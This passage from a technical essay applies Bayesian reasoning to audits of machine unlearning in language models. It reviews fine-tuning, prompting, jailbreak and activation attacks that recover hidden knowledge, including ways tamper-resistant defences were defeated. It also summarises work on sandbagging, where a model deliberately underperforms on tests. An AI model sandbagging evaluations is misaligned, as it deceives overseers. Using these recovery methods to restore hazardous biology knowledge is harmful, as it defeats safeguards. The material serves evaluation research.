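Ye also found that treating forecasts for different shares as independent inflated the usual test statistic by a median factor of 1.9. The forecasts are far from independent because hundreds of shares react to the same news on any one day. Biology questions can overlap too, for example when several concern the same virus. If the same correction applied to them, 157 questions would provide only as much information as 43 independent ones, and the figure of 30 trillion to 1 would shrink to about 5,000 to 1. The likelihood ratio for presence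 would still be 0.2, because the miss probability determines it.

### Tests that mistake a miss for forgetting

Many audits of unlearning skip this calibration and treat s as 1. They use a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, and count as forgotten every record the attack fails to recognise.

A membership attack learns to separate records the model trained on from records it never saw. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this makes audits systematically overestimate forgetting. A record that the model learned and then unlearned belongs to neither group, and unlearning may have made it unlike anything the attack learned to classify. They derive a limit on the attack's error that includes an extra term for this mismatch. An auditor who measures the attack's power on ordinary training records therefore can't assume it has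 the same power on unlearned ones.

The warning is sound, but the evidence that the errors consistently go in one direction is weaker. A higher limit on the error allows for more mistakes but doesn't show that they occur or which way they go. The main experiment used image classifiers that the researchers had retrained from scratch without the records, so the correct figure was 100% forgotten. In one setting, an attack called LiRA put it at 88% and another, RMIA, at 67%. Both attacks erred pessimistically, with false recovery rates of 12% and 33%. These rates don't measure how often the same attacks miss records that a model still retains.

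Work on language models provides better evidence of this optimism. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and then applied several unlearning methods, producing 820 candidate models. They also trained reference models that had never seen the facts to be forgotten. A common check compares an unlearned model with such a reference on the wordings used in training. A model can pass this check and still retain knowledge that a paraphrase brings out. Candidates that passed gave new wordings of the forgotten facts much higher probability than they should have. The average gap was 2.82 on a natural-log scale, while the gap between two training runs of the same reference is usually below 0.93.

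They also describe a test that could not have detected any remaining knowledge. It compares how well a model predicts the forgotten facts with how well it predicts similar facts that it never learned. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 possibilities for which four of the eight it predicts best, so even the strongest possible result has a 1 in 70 chance of arising by luck. Because they were testing up to 20 candidates at once, they rejected a candidate only if that chance was at most 1 in 400. No result could meet that threshold, so s was zero and all 820 candidates passed. When they raised the number of comparison facts to 16, which gives 4,845 possibilities, the test rejected 498 of the candidates.

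### Carrying uncertainty about s into the ratio

A tester can measure s on only a limited number of models. Suppose the tester runs the attack on ten models known to hold the knowledge and it succeeds every time. Setting s to 1 would make the likelihood ratio of a null result zero, so a single failure would prove the knowledge gone, which ten models are too few to justify. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, report that with one simple auditing method, ten runs without an error were too few to establish any leak at their required level of confidence.

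The assessor can deal with this by averaging 1 − s over the possible values of s, weighting each by its plausibility. With a uniform prior, the average s after k successes in n attempts is again (k + 1) / (n + 2).

| Successes on test models | Average s | Odds after a null result | Probability of presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
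| 100 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |

These figures use f = 0.05. If f is also uncertain, the assessor should average 1 − f separately and then divide, because averaging the ratios gives the wrong answer.

For a single null result, the ratio depends only on the average of s. If s is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95, the ratio is the same as if s were known to be 0.8. The ratio is very sensitive to that average when the attack is supposed to be good. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the ratio little, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the ratio tenfold, and it takes on the order of a hundred test models to tell 0.9 from 0.99.

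### Whether the power carries over to the audited model

More test models help only if they resemble the one under audit. Yang and Yeung's improved test rejected all 45 models that held the facts openly and accepted 44 of 45 reference models that had never seen them. By the averaging formula, a pass would lower the odds that the facts are present from 9 to 1 (90%) to 0.2 to 1 (17%). But when Yang and Yeung hid the facts with a form of suppression keyed to the names in the question, the same test rejected only 35 of 45 models. For such a model, a pass lowers the odds only to 2.2 to 1 (69%). An assessor who had seen only the first set of models would have been far too confident that the facts were gone.

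The attack's training data can matter just as much. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that the forgotten answers came back after fine-tuning on questions with the same sentence structure about different people, but not after fine-tuning on text about the same people in a different format. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when their format matches the one used for unlearning. If a tester measures high power on models unlearned with multiple-choice questions, the same attack with the same settings may have a much lower s on a model unlearned with scientific papers.

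Most test models also contain facts that researchers added by fine-tuning. These facts can respond to unlearning differently from facts learned in pretraining, as the birthdays did in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

The assessor can include this doubt in the ratio. Suppose the attack succeeded on all ten test models, so its average power on models of that kind is 0.92. The assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the audited model, if it still holds the knowledge, stores it in a way that reduces the attack's power to 0.05. The miss probability is then 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.34. A null result lowers the odds that the model still holds the knowledge from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 76%. The probability would be 44% if the attack's power on the audited model were certain to be 0.92.

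Testing another thousand models of the same kind would barely change this. Even if the attack worked on every one, the 30% doubt would keep the probability at 73%. To get below 73%, the tester needs models that were trained with the developer's own unlearning method to remove knowledge from pretraining, and that are known to still have that knowledge.

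## Why failures of weak attacks change almost nothing

A tester who cannot change a model's weights has to rely on prompts. The scores Che and colleagues published for eight unlearning methods let us estimate how often prompts miss knowledge that remains in the model.

### The power of prompting, from published scores

Six of the eight methods left a usable model, and all six models scored far above chance after tampering. We assume for now that all six still held the knowledge. Che and colleagues report that the best of five input-space attacks on each model raised the biology score by 14 percentage points for ELM, 8 for RMU, 7 for RMU + LAT, 2 for RR, and 1 each for RepNoise and PB&J.

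If a recovery means a gain of at least 10 points, the attacks succeeded on one model in six, so s is about 1/6 and the miss probability is about 5/6. Even if f is zero, which makes a failure as informative as it can be, the failure of all five attacks lowers the odds that the knowledge is still present only from 9 to 1 to 7.5 to 1. The probability falls from 90% to 88%. The failure of a single attack would lower it even less.

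With a threshold of 5 points, the attacks succeeded on three of the six models, and a null result leaves odds of 4.5 to 1 that the knowledge is gone, or a probability of 82%. But a lower threshold produces more false recoveries. The best input-space attack raised the score of the original model, which had not been through unlearning, from 70% to 75%, so a gain of 5 points may only mean that the prompt helped the model with the test. If f were 0.2 at this threshold, a null result would leave a probability of 85%.

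Six models are a very small sample. With one success in six, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's true power runs from under 1% to 64%. Even at 64%, a failed attack would leave a 76% probability that the knowledge is present, so the conclusion for the 10-point threshold is fairly safe. With three successes in six, the interval runs from 12% to 88%, and a failed attack would leave a probability between 89% and 52%. The 82% estimate is therefore much rougher than the 88% estimate.

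ELM and PB&J are also doubtful cases, because fine-tuning may have retaught them the answers. Without them, the attacks reached the 10-point threshold on none of the four remaining models. The averaging formula from earlier, (k + 1) / (n + 2), happens to give 1/6 again.

A long report of failed prompting can be weak evidence that knowledge is gone, even if it describes a great deal of work. One of the search algorithms ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times to find its text, while Che and colleagues count at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes for fine-tuning. Yet the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input-space attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of the 65.

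Che and colleagues also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples. Neither ever worked in their setting, so they left both out of the results. On models like these, s for such attacks is close to zero, so their failure should leave the odds at about 9 to 1.

We can't use the same table to measure how powerful fine-tuning is. Tampering succeeded on all six usable models, but its success is also how we know that those six held the knowledge. A model that kept its knowledge and resisted every tampering attack would have looked like a successful removal and been left out of the count, so the success rate would be 100% however many such models there were. Measuring the power of tampering requires models that we know hold the knowledge from other evidence, such as the ones in which Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays.

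### Why repeating a weak attack does not rescue it

If each attempt has a 5/6 chance of missing knowledge that is present, and the misses are independent, 20 failures in a row have a probability of about 2.6%. If the odds that the knowledge is present were 9 to 1 before the test, multiplying them by that figure leaves a probability of only 19%. So it seems a tester can make up for a weak attack by running it often enough.

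The misses are not independent, however, because every attempt is on the same model. If the attack cannot get past the way this model hides its knowledge, the twentieth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Let w be the probability, given that the knowledge is present, that the attack can never work on this model. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds if it can work. After n attempts:

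miss probability = w + (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero but the first remains, so the miss probability never falls below w. False recoveries do not lower this minimum. An attack that cannot reach the knowledge fails equally often whether or not the model holds it, so the false recoveries cancel out of the ratio.

Suppose w is 0.5. Out of 1,000 models, 900 hold the knowledge, and the attack can never work on 450 of those. However many times the tester tries, the attack will fail on these 450 and on the 100 models that have lost the knowledge. So even after endless failures, the probability that a model still holds the knowledge is 450 / 550, or 82%.

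The table compares three assumptions about an attack that succeeds on the first attempt one time in six. It shows the probability that the knowledge is present after every attempt has failed.

| Failed attempts | Misses independent | Attack can never work on half the models | Chance of success varies between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 78% | 84% | 85% |
| 10 | 59% | 82% | 84% |
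| 20 | 19% | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 82% | 79% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 82% | 67% |

The last column gives each model its own chance p of being cracked on a single attempt, instead of dividing models sharply into those the attack can crack and those it cannot. This chance is usually close to zero and occasionally high (a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which is about repeated attempts at test problems, gives the general formula for the miss probability, the chance that all n attempts fail, as the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the possible values of p. The miss probability keeps falling toward zero as attempts are added, but extremely slowly. Halving it takes about 32 times as many attempts, because the models not yet cracked are mostly the ones with the lowest chances.

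In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), language models repeatedly attempted 128 maths problems, and attackers repeatedly tried to get answers to 159 harmful requests. For any single problem or request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. Averaged over all of them, it usually fell only as a power law, as in the last column of the table. Llama 3 8B Instruct had few requests with a near-zero chance of success and did not show this slow decline. How much repetition helps therefore depends on how common the nearly hopeless cases are, and a tester who has seen only failures cannot tell how common they are.

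Repeating an attack does help when it failed through bad luck. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three fine-tuning attacks on a model protected with TAR. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on the biology questions. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. The best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the original model's score. Taking the best of five runs inflates a score a little, but far too little to explain a rise from 25% to 60%.

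They found the same problem with RepNoise, in tests of whether the model would answer harmful requests. The original code fed in the training examples in a fixed order and involved no randomness, so a hundred runs would have produced the same failure every time and given no more evidence than the first.

Before repeating an attack many times, an assessor can calculate the most that repeated failures could lower the probability that the knowledge is present. If the odds of presence start at 9 to 1, failures of that one attack can bring them down to even only if w is below 1/9. They can bring the probability down to 5% only if w is below 0.6%, and the assessor would need very good evidence that the attack works on every likely kind of hiding to justify a value that low.

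### How a strong attack becomes a weak one

Fine-tuning is usually the strongest attack available, but the term covers a wide range of procedures. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make a small Llama model forget facts about invented authors, then attacked it with different fine-tuning procedures. They measured extraction strength, which is how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest, from 0 (it cannot complete the answer) to 1 (it needs none of the answer). As a control, they ran every attack on a model that had never been trained on the forget set.

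| Attack | Unlearned model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Standard attack | 0.461 | 0.068 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.611 | 0.103 |
| Ten times the learning rate | 0.134 | 0.109 |
| Ten times the rate, SGD optimiser | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| Ten times the rate, Adagrad optimiser | 0.597 | 0.083 |
| Paraphrases of the forgotten facts only | 0.037 | 0.065 |
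| Ten passes through the data | 0.999 | 0.365 |

The standard attack makes one pass through the forget set and the retain set. Halving its learning rate turns a clear recovery into a null result. At ten times the standard rate, the training damages the model, and whether the attack recovers anything depends on the optimiser, the rule for turning errors into changes to the weights. Ten passes recover nearly everything, but by then the control has learned a lot too.

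Chen and colleagues tried 18 attack settings, and only eight recovered a meaningful amount of knowledge from any unlearned model. A tester who picked one of the 18 at random would have missed the knowledge more often than not. If the odds that the knowledge remained were 9 to 1 before the test, a failed attack would have lowered them only to 5 to 1 (83%). Chen and colleagues discard the other ten settings as uninformative about robustness, which is reasonable here because other settings proved that the knowledge was there. Discarding failed settings would be circular for a model on which no setting had ever worked, since every attack would also fail if the knowledge were truly gone.

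The most common reason an attack misses knowledge may be that its budget is too small. Ataee and Triantafillou attack every model in their study with five passes over 50 documents, at a learning rate they call the conservative end of the usual range. They note that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. This doesn't matter for their purpose, which is to rank unlearning methods, but they did not design the test to show that a low score means the knowledge has been removed.

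TAR illustrates several of the other reasons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it as a defence that trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, the first steps of an attack on the finished model produce enormous corrections, which probably wreck the model before it can recover anything. They avoided this by raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and then lowering it again. Fine-tuning then reliably restored most of the biology score, even with text from the retain set, so the attack was not simply reteaching the hazardous material.

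The format of the questions also mattered. An earlier version of TAR scored about 25% when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The same model, with its weights unchanged, scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers from the text it wrote. A later version did not have this weakness.

TAR's developers reported an average over many attacks. Qi and colleagues object that 20 of the 28 attacks in the biology tests were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An average is also the wrong summary to use with Bayes' rule, because if f is small, one clear success nearly proves that the knowledge is present, and 27 failures of similar attacks do little to weaken that evidence.

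Developers may also tune attacks on their own models less thoroughly than an outsider would. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, including five with special defences, while leaving most of the model's general ability intact. These tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so they are not direct evidence about whether knowledge was removed, but they do show how much an attack's power can depend on who tunes it.

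### Testing attacks on models that are known to hide something

Researchers can avoid the circularity in Che and colleagues' table by building models with a hidden ability and a password that reveals it. The password proves that the ability is there, so every failed attack has missed an ability the model still has. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of these models in *The Elicitation Game*. One was an ordinary password-locked model. In the other, they made the ability harder to recover with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal computation.

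On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering, which shifts a model's activations, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. So prompting had high power on one task and apparently none on another, even though the ability was hidden in the same way. A value of s measured on multiple-choice questions could therefore be badly wrong for a test of written answers. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

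*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines how far such experiments can be trusted. It is mainly about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The essay argues that fine-tuning will probably remove sandbagging if the model also underperforms on the training examples, the training penalises it for doing so, and the training is effective enough to change the behaviour.

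Each condition can fail even if the model does nothing clever to cause it. The developer may be able to obtain only a few examples. The training tasks may also differ from the test tasks in an important way. For example, if a developer trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, the model may be holding back on only one of the test tasks. The human demonstrations may also be worse than what the model could do in its own way, so copying them hides its full ability.

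The essay's main reason for optimism is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a model should be able to learn it from a few examples. This applies only partly to unlearning. A few examples might also remove a single block on everything to do with biology. But if unlearning has hidden each fact separately, there is no one rule to learn, and recovering some facts may not help recover the others.

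Redwood also notes that in all the password experiments, developers built the models to underperform, and a model that hides something for another reason may respond differently to training. It says that testing several quite different kinds of hiding would help, and this seems right for unlearning too. Password experiments can also confirm recovery only up to a level of performance that someone has already seen. This is less of a problem for unlearned knowledge, because the original model's score shows roughly how much there was to recover.

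### A null result that a new attack overturned

Sometimes nobody can know that an attack is weak until someone invents a better one. Ha, Park and Yoon (*Unlearning's Blind Spots*, 2026) studied image classifiers that had been made to forget a whole class of picture, such as one of the ten in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. They first tried a kind of fine-tuning attack that works on language models, making a single pass over a sample of forgotten images. The attack recovered little, except from models unlearned with one method, which it also damaged.

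They then looked at the features, the numbers the classifier computes for an image just before it chooses a class. Images from the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster, so the classifier could tell them apart from other images and had only stopped giving them their own label. Ha and colleagues therefore averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and used the average to rebuild the part of the last layer that recognises the class. They call this the Prototypical Relearning Attack. It raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 99.98% in a classifier unlearned with Boundary Expand, to 95% in one unlearned with SalUn, and to 84% in one unlearned with DELETE.

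If an assessor had assumed that fine-tuning was as powerful here as on language models, say with s at 0.9, they would have lowered the odds from 9 to 1 to about 0.9 to 1 after the first attack failed. That would have been a serious mistake for at least Boundary Expand and SalUn.

However, the new attack has a high false recovery rate. A classifier retrained without any examples of the class reached 58.7% under the same attack. Features learned from other pictures are evidently good enough to identify much of a new class from five examples. The 71% that the attack recovered after another unlearning method, UNSC, is therefore only weak evidence of leftover knowledge. The retrained model is the right comparison for deciding whether knowledge survived unlearning. Ha and colleagues do not treat it as the standard, because their goal is to prevent anyone from restoring the class by any means.

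They also built a defence, Spotter, which scatters the features of the forgotten images so that their average is useless. With Spotter at its stronger setting, their attack reached only 0.24%, compared with 58.7% for a classifier that had never seen the class, so the low score reflects training against the attack rather than ignorance of the class. When they added Spotter to SalUn, a small cluster of forgotten images remained, and they concede that an attacker who happened to draw examples from it could partly restore the class. Five images chosen at random will seldom all come from that cluster, so the attack can fail repeatedly while some of the class is still recoverable.

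## Combining results from different attacks

Testers usually run more than one attack, and an assessor may have to weigh a dozen results that don't all agree. The simplest method is to multiply the odds that the knowledge is present by each result's likelihood ratio. Suppose two attacks each have s at 0.8 and f at 0.05, and both fail. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.21, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to 1.9 to 1 after the first failure and 0.4 to 1 after the second, a probability of 29%. A third such failure would lower the probability to 8%.

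This works only if the results are independent given each hypothesis. Among models that hold the knowledge, one attack failing must not make another more likely to fail, and the same must be true among models that have lost it. The results can still be correlated overall, and they will be if the attacks are informative, because the first failure makes it more likely that the knowledge is gone and therefore that the next attack will fail too.

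A more general rule needs no independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* gives it for any number of results. For two failures it is:

P(A and B fail if present) = P(A fails if present) × P(B fails if present and A has failed)

Simple multiplication replaces the last term with B's ordinary miss probability. Doctors who combine tests can make the same mistake. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second is worse than usual at detecting the illness in people the first missed. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* gives the product formula for independent tests and warns that for dependent tests the formula "is wrong and will lead to incorrect inferences".

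Whether attacks give independent results on models without the knowledge matters mostly for interpreting successes. If two attacks each have f at 0.05 and their results are independent, the chance that both falsely appear to succeed is 1 in 400. But if both help the model exploit the same shortcut in the questions, the chance may be close to 1 in 20, and two successes are then only slightly stronger evidence than one.

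### Attacks that share a weakness

Different searches can fail for the same reason, as the search for Air France Flight 447 shows. The aircraft crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon designed to send out sound under water, but two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. If the beacons were dead, neither ship could have heard them, and a third ship would not have helped. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) argues that the calculation of where the wreck lay should then have allowed both for dead beacons and for working beacons that the ships had missed. It adds that working beacons would very probably have led the ships to the wreck.

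To measure how far attacks on language models exploit the same weaknesses, Che and colleagues recorded how much each of 11 attacks raised the biology score of each of their 65 unlearned models. Three underlying patterns, known as principal components, explained 89% of the variation, so the 11 attacks are closer to three separate tests than to 11.

Attacks that work in similar ways tended to succeed on the same models. Correlations between the input-space attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, while those between the tampering attacks were weaker and more varied. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text and pruning behaved much like some of the prompting attacks, so an attack that changes the weights doesn't necessarily test anything new.

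The two most effective prompting attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the models that hold the knowledge and never succeed on models that don't (f = 0). One failure lowers the odds that the knowledge is still there from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. A second failure would lower the probability to 69% if the attacks were independent, but only to 81% if their successes had a correlation of 0.88.

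The correlations may be somewhat too high. The 65 models include eight snapshots from each training run, and an early snapshot has lost so little knowledge that no attack can restore much. This alone makes the attacks seem to agree, although Che and colleagues reduced the effect in the component analysis by giving more weight to models with better unlearning. The 89% figure mostly reflects the attacks with the largest gains, which were fine-tuning attacks, so it is less informative about differences among the weaker attacks.

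Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks help predict the worst result that any input-space attack will achieve. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input-space attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering attacks. This raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%. The best sets of three attacks all included both kinds. But tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of how well input-space attacks do on average.

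This gain is modest, but the test made a larger one hard to achieve because GCG and AutoPrompt are so alike that the results of either one predict the other's well. A new kind of prompt might resemble the existing ones less, and a tester who had run only prompting attacks would then be less able to predict its success.

### Multiplying within each hiding mechanism

If the attacks share weaknesses because they struggle with the same hiding mechanisms, the assessor can correct for this by multiplying separately for each mechanism. Let a₁ and b₁ be the powers of attacks A and B against mechanism 1, and so on. Then:

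joint miss probability = w₁(1 − a₁)(1 − b₁) + w₂(1 − a₂)(1 − b₂) + w₃(1 − a₃)(1 − b₃) + …

In the earlier example with three mechanisms, an automatic search for a piece of text failed, which left a 78% probability that the knowledge was present. Suppose the tester now tries hand-written jailbreak prompts. Their power is 0.8 against an output block, 0.3 against disrupted computation and zero if the model hides each fact separately.

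| Hiding mechanism | Weight | Text search misses | Jailbreaks miss | Weight × both misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output block | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| Disrupted computation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| Each fact hidden separately | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

If f is zero, the odds that the knowledge is present are now 2.5 to 1, a probability of 72%. Multiplying the overall miss rates, 0.40 and 0.43, would have given a joint miss probability of 0.17 and a 61% probability that the knowledge is present. Out of 900 models that hold the knowledge, both attacks would miss 252, while multiplying the rates gives 155. The multiplied figure is too low because the jailbreaks detect the knowledge in 57% of all the models that hold it, but in only 30% of those that the text search has missed.

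The formula comes from work on finding faults in computer programs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give each fault a difficulty, which is the chance that a particular procedure misses it. They prove that the chance of two procedures both missing a fault equals the product of their average miss probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulties, which measures whether the same faults are difficult for both. When someone repeats one procedure, the covariance can't be negative, so multiplying the averages never overstates the chance of missing a fault and nearly always understates it. With two different procedures, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then misses faults less often than multiplying the averages would suggest.

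The table compares three attacks that the tester could have combined with the text search. The activation shift has power 0.9 against disrupted computation, which it may be able to undo, but only 0.1 against an output block and 0 against separately hidden facts.

| Attack added to the text search | Its own miss probability | Simple product | Joint miss probability | Presence after both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
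| Another text search of the same kind | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 73% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 72% |
| Activation shift | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 62% |

The jailbreaks hardly improve on a second text search, although they look like a different attack. The activation shift is the weakest of the three attacks by itself but the most useful in combination, because it works where the text search fails. Littlewood and colleagues admit that such a negative covariance may be unlikely between programs written by separate teams. They think diversity is more likely to help in fault finding, where engineers can choose procedures that target different faults.

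The formula still assumes that the attacks are independent within each mechanism, which may also be false. For example, all the attacks may share a faulty scoring method, like the one that made an early version of TAR seem to lack the knowledge until Qi and colleagues changed how they posed and scored the questions. If there is a 10% chance that the scoring would hide any recovery, the joint miss probability in the example rises from 0.28 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.28, or 0.35, and the probability that the knowledge is present rises from 72% to 76%.

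### Choosing the next attack

If the knowledge is still present after the text search and the jailbreaks have failed, there is now a 60% chance that the model disrupts the computation, a 36% chance that it hides each fact separately, and only a 4% chance that it blocks the output. Suppose the tester has time for one more attack.

| Third attack | Power before any test | Power after two failures | Presence if it fails |
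|---|---|---|---|
| Another text search of the same kind | 0.60 | 0.16 | 68% |
| Activation shift | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53% |

To choose among attacks with similarly low f, the tester should multiply each attack's power against each mechanism by that mechanism's current weight, add up the results, and run the attack with the highest total. An attack's average success rate in published work can be a bad guide, because it reflects the weights as they were before the earlier attacks failed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* mentions a similar proposal in medicine, to use the dependence between tests to decide their order.

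A tester with limited computing time also has to decide how to divide it among attacks. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe the general problem as dividing a fixed number of hours among areas to maximize the chance of finding the object. That chance is the sum over all areas of the probability that the object is there times the probability that the planned hours would find it. The tester may therefore do better to run two short attacks on different mechanisms than a long one on a single mechanism.

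No attack in the example can recover separately hidden facts, so however many times the tester repeated them, the joint miss probability would never fall below 0.1, or the probability of presence below 47%. Suppose a new attack works on one fact at a time, with power 0.5 against separate hiding and none against anything else. At the start, it would have been the worst choice, with a power of only 0.05. After the text search, the jailbreaks and the activation shift have all failed, its power is 0.39, while repeating any of those three would have a power of at most 0.13. If the new attack fails too, the probability of presence falls from 53% to 41%.

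Such an attack would be hard to build without raising f. If the tester optimises a separate prompt for each question, the prompt may force the model to give the right answer even if the model doesn't contain that knowledge. Che and colleagues therefore optimised each of their attacks to work on any question, but this probably makes the attacks weaker against facts that are hidden one by one.

### One success among several failures

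Suppose the activation shift succeeds after the text search and the jailbreaks have failed. The two failures left a 72% probability that the knowledge is present. The success raises this probability by an amount that depends on f for the activation shift. The table allows for false recoveries whether the knowledge is present or absent.

| f of the activation shift | Odds after two failures and a success | Probability of presence |
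|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 138 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 29 to 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

With f at 0.05, the success alone would have given odds of 65 to 1 that the knowledge is still present, or a probability of 98%. The two earlier failures more than halve those odds but lower the probability by only one or two percentage points. The success also makes it about 96% likely that any remaining knowledge is hidden by disrupted computation, and the text search and the jailbreaks were weak at finding knowledge hidden that way. An assessor should therefore not simply count the two failures against the one success.

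A single successful attack nearly proves that the knowledge remains if the attack could not have supplied the answers. For example, Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's biology score with a few examples from the retain set. Feng and colleagues note that five examples were enough to bring the score within two points of the original model's. Better test-taking might explain some of the gain but hardly all of it.

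A later failure can largely cancel a less clear success. Suppose an attack with s at 0.8 and f at 0.05 succeeds, which raises the odds that the knowledge remains to 144 to 1. A much better attack, with s at 0.99 against every mechanism and f at 0.01, then fails, and the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1. Few failures deserve this much weight, because hardly anyone has shown that an attack works against every way a model might hide knowledge. The tester would do better to repeat the successful attack on a model that never had the knowledge.

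When f is close to 1, each success multiplies the odds by about 1, so more successes hardly help. The soft-token attack studied by Chen and colleagues is an example. One soft token was enough to make a model produce 150 random characters, which is longer than any text in the set of facts about invented authors. With 10,000 optimisation steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens could make the model produce every answer the researchers tried. They compare the attack to a form of training in which the model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt learns.

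Lynch and colleagues tested a model that had been made to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Two jailbreak prompts modestly raised its measured familiarity with the books. Fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of their text, brought it close to the original model. The fine-tuning result is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because those sentences could have taught the model about the books again. Better evidence is that the unlearned model, without any attack, answered trivia questions about as well as the original.

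### Partial recoveries

Attacks often recover part of the knowledge, and the amount varies between attacks. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked many unlearned models, both by prompting them and by perturbing their activations. They scored each reply by how much of the correct answer appeared in it, in order. The table gives results for two versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned facts about 30 famous people, one through training to refuse and the other through gradient ascent.

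| Attack | Trained to refuse | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| None, before unlearning | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| None, after unlearning | 0.456 | 0.274 |
| Prompt to play an obedient agent | 0.805 | 0.157 |
| Related questions with answers in the prompt | 0.804 | 0.024 |
| Optimised text | 0.399 | 0.405 |
| Optimised soft tokens | 0.664 | 0.437 |
| Activation perturbation | 0.525 | 0.538 |

The role-play prompt restored the original score of the model trained to refuse, but made the gradient-ascent model do worse. Perturbing the activations roughly doubled the gradient-ascent model's score and helped the refusal-trained model much less. We would expect this pattern if the two training methods hid the knowledge in different ways. A tester who ran only one of these attacks could have missed most of the knowledge that remained in one of the models.

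Some attacks scored lower than the model did with no attack. These low scores show that the attack confused the model. They don't show that the knowledge is gone, because an attack can't remove knowledge that the model displayed without it. Averaging the results would be a serious mistake here. The seven attacks on the gradient-ascent model, including two combinations of prompts that the table leaves out, average 0.23, which is lower than the 0.27 the model scored with no attack.

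The scores must depend on style or wording as well as knowledge, because a model unlearned with NPO scored 0.869 with no attack, higher than the original model had before unlearning. The study also had no control model that had never learned about these people, and one would be hard to provide because they are famous. A small rise is therefore hard to interpret, but a return from 0.456 to 0.805 is strong evidence that the refusals had only hidden the knowledge.

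When two attacks each score slightly above chance, the tester can check whether they recovered the same answers. Suppose each gets 51 of 157 four-option questions right, or 32%. If both sets of answers were independent guesses, the two attacks would share about 17 right answers, and seldom more than 22. An overlap of 30 would mean that something other than luck was helping the model with particular questions. This could be remaining knowledge or a shortcut, such as choosing the longest answer. Running both attacks on a model that never had the knowledge would help to show which. If the overlap is smaller on that model, two scores that are unconvincing separately may together be good evidence that the tested model still has the knowledge.

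### When a probe and a fine-tuning attack disagree

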